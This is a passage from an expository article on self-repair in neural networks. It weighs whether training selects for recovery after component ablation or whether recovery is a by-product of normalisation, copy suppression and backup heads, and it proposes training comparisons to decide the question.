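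More recent work shows that performance can improve without the old mechanism coming back. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the leak from closed gates in Qwen2.5-0.5B, further training narrowed the loss gap to the control model, but damping stayed near zero. In Hou and Yurtsever's experiments on changing data, the controller did bring the expert loads back towards their target while the router adapted to the new text, and the imbalance remained without a controller. What retraining restores therefore depends on which errors the training measures.

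### The puzzle of unused robustness

McGrath and colleagues' "natural dropout" conjecture is that a defence against damage a network never suffers in use helps during training, when an update may accidentally break a component. The benefit depends on how often components break. In the example above, if each part fails with probability $p$, a single part has an average loss of $p$, and a responding backup reduces it to $p^2$. The saving is 0.25 when parts fail half of the time, but only about 0.001 when they fail once in a thousand. If accidental breakage is rare, even a small drop in the intact network's performance could outweigh the benefit. Breakage would matter more if a damaged component stayed damaged for many updates or if its failure caused very large errors.

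Damage during training can also create a backup in a simpler way. While a component is damaged, gradient updates strengthen whatever else can reduce the error, including other components with some of the same ability. If the damaged component later recovers, the others may keep part of what they learned. Correcting that one error would then have produced a backup, even if training does not generally favor networks that survive damage.

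The by-product explanation doesn't require any breakage, because the mechanisms known to contribute to self-repair either do something useful in the intact network or follow from its design. Normalisation keeps activations at a manageable size, copy suppression improves ordinary predictions, and some backup heads copy names in other texts. McGrath and colleagues mention another possibility, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Removing one component might then leave part of its signal in others.

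The by-product explanation currently has better support because it relies on functions that researchers have observed in undamaged networks. It does not rule out selection, since training could favour a component for its everyday function and also strengthen its response to accidental losses. The explanation must also account for the amount of repair, because a useful everyday function doesn't by itself predict that later components will replace most of a lost signal.

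Restarts in generated text differ from recovery after ablation because training can reward them directly. Models encounter mistakes in their own text when people use them, and training data can contain people correcting themselves. Finding that a model learned to correct its text would not suggest that it had also learned to repair missing attention heads.

### Training comparisons that could decide the question

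To find out whether training selects for recovery, researchers would need to train matched networks and measure how later components respond to the same ablations. Comparing finished models from different families can't show this because the models differ in too many ways.

| Comparison | Expected if training selects for recovery | Expected if recovery is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Drop layers at different rates | Repair increases with the rate | Repair changes little |
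| Drop only one chosen layer | Repair increases mainly for that layer | Repair stays similar across layers |
| Save ordinary training runs at many points and record accidental breakage | More breakage is followed by more repair | Repair appears along with useful functions such as copy suppression |
| Remove a suspected source of repair and train again from the start | Other mechanisms take over the repair | Repair stays low even if ordinary performance is just as good |

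The first two comparisons would show whether training can select for recovery when researchers impose the damage. Only the third tests whether accidental breakage has this effect in ordinary training. A correlation would not show that the breakage caused the recovery, since an unstable run may differ in other ways. To test this, researchers could train two copies from the same checkpoint, briefly damage a component in one, and check later whether that copy compensates better when the same component is removed.

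Dropout can change how much each head contributes, so removing the same head from two networks may remove different amounts of signal. Matching the amount of signal removed, fixing the final normalisation factor and comparing networks with similar loss would reduce this problem. Freezing the later components would then show whether training had produced parts that respond when a head is removed or only more copies that were active all along.
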